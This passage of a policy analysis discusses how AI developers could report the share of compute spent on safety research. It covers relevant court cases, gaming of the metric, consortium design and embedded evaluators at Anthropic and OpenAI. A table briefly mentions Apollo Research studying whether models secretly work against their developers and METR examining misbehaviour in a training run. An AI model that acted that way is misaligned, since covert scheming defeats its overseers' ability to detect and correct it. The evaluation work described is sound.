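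*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) was less favourable to the government. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that might protect public health. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement. The lead opinion reasoned that publishing the lists would destroy valuable trade secrets. It also rejected the argument that companies had accepted the terms by continuing to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts, because selling a legal product is not a favour from the state. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about selling raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), and distinguished Monsanto's case as one about dangerous pesticides. A court would have to decide whether frontier AI is similar enough to dangerous pesticides for the reasoning in Monsanto's case to apply.

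A requirement to publish the safety share would probably survive this kind of challenge. Tobacco companies could explain how a rival would use a recipe, but a developer would have trouble explaining how a rival would use a figure such as 6%. Even if a court ruled that the share was a trade secret, compensation would depend on how much value the company had lost, which might be close to nothing. A law that made companies publish chip counts for each project would be much closer to the Massachusetts law.

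A confidential filing is safer still, because the harm in both cases came from letting outsiders see or benefit from the information. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can also go to prison. Lawmakers should say from the start which figures a new mandate will make public. SB 53 keeps the risk summaries that developers send to California's emergency office out of public records. If the state later decided to publish summaries it had already received, developers could compare their position to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978.

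The state has so far prevailed in the first big case about AI companies' secrets. A California law in force since January 2026 makes developers publish a summary of the data used to train their models, including the approximate number of data points, which can be given as a range. xAI sued, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. The judge accepted that details of training data could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown what was special about its own. A developer that wanted to block a requirement to report its safety share would likewise have to show specifically why that figure was a trade secret. But the ruling was preliminary, and a company with better evidence could do better.

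### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. The most lenient test for compelled speech comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

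A disclosure requirement failed that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was about services the centers did not provide and abortion was a controversial subject. A separate notice for unlicensed centers failed because it was too burdensome and the state had offered little evidence that it was needed.

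*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the decision that most threatens a safety mandate, because it binds the federal trial courts in California. A California law had required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about them. The federal appeals court for the western states held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because the reports were not ordinary commercial speech and made companies take positions on contested political questions. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce that part of the law.

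A developer could argue that "safety research" is a contested category too, and could quote Westover and Sheffield, who want the mandate but admit that the boundary between capabilities work and other work is fuzzy. The state's best reply is that it is asking for a count rather than an opinion. In the social media case, each company had to explain its own definition, whereas a mandate would supply one for every company to apply. The judge in xAI's case reasoned similarly, finding that the training-data law did not require the company to give its opinions and that customers could use the facts to judge its models.

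A requirement to report "chip-hours used for jobs that meet the definition in section 3" would therefore be much harder to attack than a requirement to state what share of research was "responsible". The chip-hours figure is a factual statement, even if the company thinks the definition is silly. In 2015 a different appeals court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not make companies say that their products had not been found to be "conflict free", a label that implied moral blame for a war in central Africa. A mandate could avoid this problem by letting a company add a note saying that it disagrees with the official definition and explaining how it would count its own work.

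Filing in confidence helps less with free-speech objections than with trade secrets. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court that ruled for X Corp. also blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. Businesses would have filed those assessments with the state in confidence, but the court still objected to making them give opinions on the subject. A requirement to file a confidential log of chips, jobs and hours would very probably be lawful because it doesn't call for such opinions, but a requirement to write an essay on whether the company does enough for safety might not be.

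### Relabelling, foreign developers and a number that becomes a target

The most serious objection to a mandate is that companies will relabel their research as safety work. Today a developer gains little by calling a capabilities project "alignment", but if the law required every developer to publish the share of its effort that goes to safety, project managers would have a reason to find a safety purpose for their work. Some projects, such as training a model to follow instructions, already have one.

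Westover and Sheffield designed their definition to resist this. They point out that calling everything a developer does "capabilities" would be simple and impossible to game, but would give companies no credit for using compute on safety. As a compromise, they exclude some kinds of work from the category. They also suggest dropping the exception for narrow safety work if people find it too hard to judge. That would suit a cap on capabilities research, but developers would then have nothing to report under a safety mandate.

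A strict rule that counts all mixed research as capabilities could discourage responsible precautions, because a company would get no credit for a safety method that also made its model more useful, as some of the best methods do. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses a similar risk in laws that apply above a compute threshold. Its seven principles for counting compute are meant to prevent gaming without discouraging responsible precautions.

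Random checks can catch relabelling if there is enough of it. Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 projects gives bigger projects a higher chance of selection. If relabelled work made up 10% of the compute outside capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one relabelled project. If readers recognised only one in three such projects, the chance of catching any in a single report would fall to 64%, though it would rise over several reports. If only 2% of the compute were relabelled, readers who recognised every relabelled project would still have only a 45% chance of catching one. So a company could probably inflate its figure slightly without being caught, but doubling its safety share by relabelling would be risky.

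A mandate could also count only research that outsiders can inspect. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, where Dean, Larsen and Lifland work on these proposals, favours a minimum share of compute for "transparent" safety research. This would make relabelling harder, because a company that counted capabilities research as safety research would have to show its secrets to anyone who checked. The rule would also exclude safety research that a company has good reason to keep private, such as work on how to get past a model's safeguards.

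The objection that an American mandate might not reach every Chinese or European company is weaker. Critics of AI regulation often warn that it will help China, which is a serious argument against a limit on research, but a duty to report doesn't slow anyone's research. Its main burdens on the covered companies are the record-keeping and whatever rivals learn, which is very little if the reported share is rounded. Even for a limit on research, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic one is valuable despite the threat from China and should give way to an international one if possible. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If that ratio is right, American companies have most of the compute that the public would want to know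 about.

Gaps within the United States may matter more. Under SB 53's revenue threshold, a startup that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would not have to report, even if it trained one of the largest models in the world. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make. They also note that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. If each state wrote its own definition of safety work, a developer would have three legal safety shares, and the public would again be comparing figures based on different definitions.

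Finally, once people reward a number, companies start to aim for it instead of what it is supposed to measure. The example company uses 64% of its compute on capabilities and 4% on safety research, and leaves 7% idle. If it used 3 points of the idle compute to rerun old safety tests, safety's share of its research compute would rise from about 6% to 10%, with no benefit to anyone. A team that found a way to run a good safety test with half the compute would lower that share, so its managers might not welcome the improvement.

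Dean and Larsen's headline figure, capabilities research as a share of all compute, partly avoids this problem. Running pointless tests on idle chips would leave it at 64%. To lower it, a company would have to do less capabilities research, hide some of it or buy more chips for other purposes. A mandate could require companies to publish that figure next to the safety share, along with a count of full-time safety staff, because compute figures barely reflect the work of people who write policies or study a model's answers by hand. A company could inflate the staff count by hiring safety researchers and giving them nothing to do, but that would be expensive and the researchers would probably object.

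## What a voluntary consortium could overcome

Developers could adopt a common reporting standard without waiting for a law. Several already belong to a voluntary body that writes shared safety guidance, and two have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Either approach could in principle produce comparable safety figures, but neither has yet.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Their joint statement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised technical evaluations and a public library of solutions to support best practices and standards. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Membership* page lists these six companies, as does a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki. The members do not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

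The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit in the US tax category for trade associations and similar groups. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board. It does not lobby. It works to identify best practices and support standards, advance the science of AI safety and security, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. It concentrates on severe threats such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

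The Forum published an issue brief in 2024 on measuring the compute used to train a model, so its members have some experience of working out how to count a resource. It does not appear to have defined safety effort or collected its members' figures for it. It has announced the size of its AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research and started in 2023 with a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spent more than that on compute every two and a half hours, on average.

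The Forum does not mention antitrust safeguards in the description of its mission and governance. Trade associations usually have a lawyer at meetings and a list of forbidden topics, and the Forum may well have both. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about risks, but Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agreement would allow members to discuss staff numbers or compute.

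A government-backed alternative is not ready either. The Trump administration proposed a center where AI companies could share threat information with one another and with officials. In February 2026, an official said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

### Designing a lawful consortium

The Forum could pay for a definition of safety effort, but its board is a poor choice to write it because each member would help decide its own score. A separate body, with researchers, auditors and smaller developers in the majority, could publish a draft, take comments for three months, answer them in public and hear appeals. Developers would describe the kinds of work they do and test the draft on invented cases, such as a training run that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and also makes it better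 at following ordinary ones. They could do this without revealing how many chips they use for such work.

Each company would then decide alone whether to use the definition. It could publish its own share, send it only to an aggregator, do both or do neither. The body should not openly poll companies on their plans, and companies should not disclose those plans to each other.

The aggregator would collect figures only for a year that had ended. If companies sent their 2026 figures in April 2027 and the aggregator published in July, the newest data would be six months old and the oldest eighteen. Its contract would forbid it to show one company's figures to another or to sell members private comparisons, which was roughly Agri Stats' business. Everyone would get the same combined result on publication day, along with the number of companies included in it.

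Before the first collection, the companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They would not share prices or current capacity, or promise to do more or less research, so the antitrust risk is about as low as it can be for an exchange between competitors. The remaining risk comes mainly from the small number of competitors.

### What members can work out from an average

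An unweighted average hides individual figures only from people who know too few of them. Anyone who knows all but one can find the last by subtraction:

missing share = number of members × average − sum of the known shares

Suppose a consortium has two members, with safety shares of 6% and 10%, and publishes the average of 8%. The company at 6% can double the average and subtract its own share to get the other company's 10%. The other company can do the same, so the average hides the individual shares only from the public.

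The earlier group of five, whose shares also averaged 8%, is safer because its member at 12% can work out only that the other four average 7%. But any four members that privately pooled their figures could find the fifth's by the same subtraction.

A change in membership can reveal a company's share without any pooling. If five companies average 8% one year, and a sixth joins the next year and the average rises to 9%, the sum of the shares has risen from 40 to 54 percentage points. The newcomer's share must then be 14%, unless the original five have changed theirs.

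Rounding the average helps, and it helps more in a larger group because the subtraction multiplies the rounding error by the number of members.

| Members | Who can work out one company's share | Error if the average is rounded to the nearest percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The other member | Up to 1 point |
| 5 | Any four together | Up to 2.5 points |
| 20 | Any nineteen together | Up to 10 points |

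Other statistics can reveal more than an average does. The median and the lowest of five companies' shares are each one company's exact figure. Readers would soon start guessing which company each figure belonged to, even if no names were published.

### Adding up figures that nobody sees

Companies that do not trust an aggregator could use secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a result from several parties' data without any party revealing its own. The simplest version calculates a sum. If three companies have shares of 12, 6 and 3, each splits its number into three random-looking pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The pieces must add up to the company's share, ignoring the hundreds, so a total of 212 counts as 12.

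| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (12) | 45 | 80 | 87 | 12 |
| Company B (6) | 30 | 91 | 85 | 6 |
| Company C (3) | 62 | 17 | 24 | 3 |
| Sum each company announces | 37 | 88 | 96 | 21 |

Company A adds the three pieces it holds and announces 37, and the other two announce 88 and 96. Those add up to 221. Dropping the hundreds leaves 21, which is the true total. The average is therefore 7, and no company has seen another's share. Employers in Boston have used a method of this kind to pool data on what they pay men and women.

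This removes the risk that an aggregator leaks the figures, but the subtraction problem remains because it comes from the total itself. B and C can add their figures of 6 and 3, subtract the 9 from the total of 21, and find that A's figure is 12. A court would also care more about what competitors learned than about the software they used to learn it. Since nobody sees the inputs, a company can enter a false figure unless an auditor has checked it first.

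Adding random noise to the average would protect members better but make the result much less useful. If a company's share could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, one company could move the average of five by up to 4 points, so hiding its share would take noise of about 4 points, which is half the size of an 8% average. With 100 companies, noise of about 0.2 points would be enough, but there are fewer frontier developers than that.

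### Who would join, and on whose definition

A shared definition of safety effort is probably the most valuable thing a consortium could produce. Any company could use it, including one that never joined, and lawmakers could copy it. Members would also reveal less by pooling their figures than by publishing them, though pooling is still a risk in a small group.

An industry average gives readers something to compare a single company's figure with, which helps the first company to publish, though it does not show which company does more. Anthropic's 6% would look respectable beside an average of 4% and poor beside one of 10%. For now, readers can compare it only with the older benchmarks of 20% and one-third.

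The average could also embarrass companies that contribute to it. Take the four developers from earlier, at 12, 8, 6 and 2. If their average of 7 were published, the companies at 12 and 8 would have a reason to show that they are above it, which would expose the other two. The company at 2 can foresee this and stay out, just as several low-scoring companies skipped the Future of Life Institute's survey. The published average would then rise from 7 to 8.7, making the industry look better than it is.

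Companies might also push for a definition that favors them. Suppose company A uses 4% of its compute for safety research and 10% for misuse classifiers, while company B uses 8% and 2%. Excluding classifiers puts B ahead by 8% to 4%, and including them puts A ahead by 14% to 10%. Each company would prefer the definition that puts it ahead, but the broad one raises both figures and doubles the average from 6% to 12%, so B might well accept it. An independent drafting body could resist this pressure, or require separate figures for research and classifiers, as long as it did not depend on A and B for its budget.

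Checking the figures is harder still for a voluntary body. An aggregator can spot totals that don't add up, but it can't tell when a company has relabelled a hundred capabilities experiments as safety work. Agri Stats audited its figures, and its customers had a commercial reason to want accurate ones. AI developers have little comparable reason to want their safety shares audited. The consortium could expel a member that cheated, but its average would then cover one fewer company.

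### Promises to publish if others do

A company that does not want to go first could promise to publish once its competitors do. An independent body could hold each company's figures sealed and release them only if enough companies have submitted theirs. The number of companies required would matter a great deal.

In the example with shares of 12, 8, 6 and 2, a company that reported lost the equivalent of 3 points of safety share. Suppose 2 of those points came from being the only company in the headlines, so a company that publishes alongside others loses just 1. If the body publishes only once it has at least two figures, the companies at 12, 8 and 6 all send theirs. The company at 6 ends up with 5. If it stayed silent, it would be grouped with the company at 2 and judged to be at their average of 4.

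If the body requires three participants, the company at 6 can block the release by holding back. The company at 12 then does best to publish alone, and the public estimates each silent company at 5.3, which is slightly better for the company at 6 than the 5 it would have had. Requiring more participants therefore gives a veto to a company with little to gain, even though it looks safer to each company.

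A promise that depends on competitors creates a legal difficulty because it looks like an offer, and their matching promises look like acceptance. Having each company sign separately with the independent body might not solve this. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose a minimum ticket price on later showings. The letter named all eight, so each knew the others had received the request. The Supreme Court allowed the trial court to infer an agreement from the distributors' compliance, without proof that they had talked to one another.

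An agreement to publish last year's safety shares is much less harmful than one to raise ticket prices. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and find little wrong with it, particularly if everyone could read the results. The legal risk would rise quickly if the agreement covered next year's shares or set a minimum share. A cautious company could get some of the benefit without an agreement by publishing its own share and waiting to see who followed, as OpenAI did with its loss curve. The independent body could also name a publication day each year so that several companies could publish together without having promised to.

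### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to try a different voluntary approach. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", was commercially sensitive. It said it would instead show more to evaluators and have them publish their conclusions.

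Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops and desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported the terms. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but Anthropic decides what falls into the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

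These terms seem stricter than those for METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which let the company redact anything non-public. Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. It acknowledged in the same post that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

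OpenAI began more cautiously. The principles it published in September included time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The terms below come from the assessors and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
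|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks on site; a handful of models and selected tests |
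| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own researchers and software, working mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

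Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the people it sends and decides on its requests for more access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce controls its report and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

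### Whether evaluators could certify a safety share

None of these agreements is known to include certifying a safety share. The closest attempt was METR's planned check of how Anthropic split its compute, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

An evaluator could fairly easily check how a company sorts its jobs. Suppose the evaluator draws 300 jobs from the company's research log, giving every chip-hour the same chance of selection, and finds that 18 are safety work. The estimated safety share of chip-hours is then 6%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 9%. A sample of 2,000 jobs would narrow the range to between 5% and 7%. At ten minutes a job, reviewing the larger sample would take around 330 hours, or a week and a half for a team of six.

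The evaluator would need the contracts and bills that show whether the log is complete, and permission to ask researchers what their jobs were for. Apollo's terms could make such conversations hard to use in a published report. A ban on publishing results about internal models, like the one Transluce accepted, might be worse, since a developer does much of its research on models it has not released. But a certificate would require publishing very little, such as a statement that the evaluator had examined the records and found a share of between 5% and 7%. The contract should bar the company from redacting that statement, or one saying that the evaluator refused to certify the figure.

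A certificate also needs a definition to refer to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. A safety share could be one of the first such claims, since it is a count rather than a forecast. But without a shared definition, an evaluator could confirm only that a company had followed its own rules. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, similarly said that inconsistent methods make the results of safety tests hard to compare.

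METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply one definition of safety effort to both. It would have to separate the teams working with each company to avoid passing secrets between competitors. Publishing only the average of the two companies' shares of effort devoted to safety would not keep those shares confidential, because each company could use its own to calculate the other's.

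Evaluators have begun setting standards for themselves. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should help readers compare one evaluator's access with another's.

### Doubts about the evaluators' independence

Critics of OpenAI's program mostly object to the level of access it gives assessors. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to go through OpenAI to have substantive conversations with employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other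 staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but has not kept Altman's promise, and he considers Goodfire's role close to contract work.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also had only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. Anthropic can ask METR to leave, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away, because they work for the government.

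METR has since given some evidence of independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. New funding may also ease the staffing problem. METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Social ties would matter less when measuring a safety share than when judging risk, because a second evaluator could repeat the count from the same logs.

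The company's control over access is more serious. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the assessment team, who declined, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic could stop the compute check by taking it off the list, without expelling anyone.

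Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A company could address part of the problem sooner by signing a multi-year contract that guarantees an annual check of its safety share and bars the company from cancelling the check after seeing a draft.
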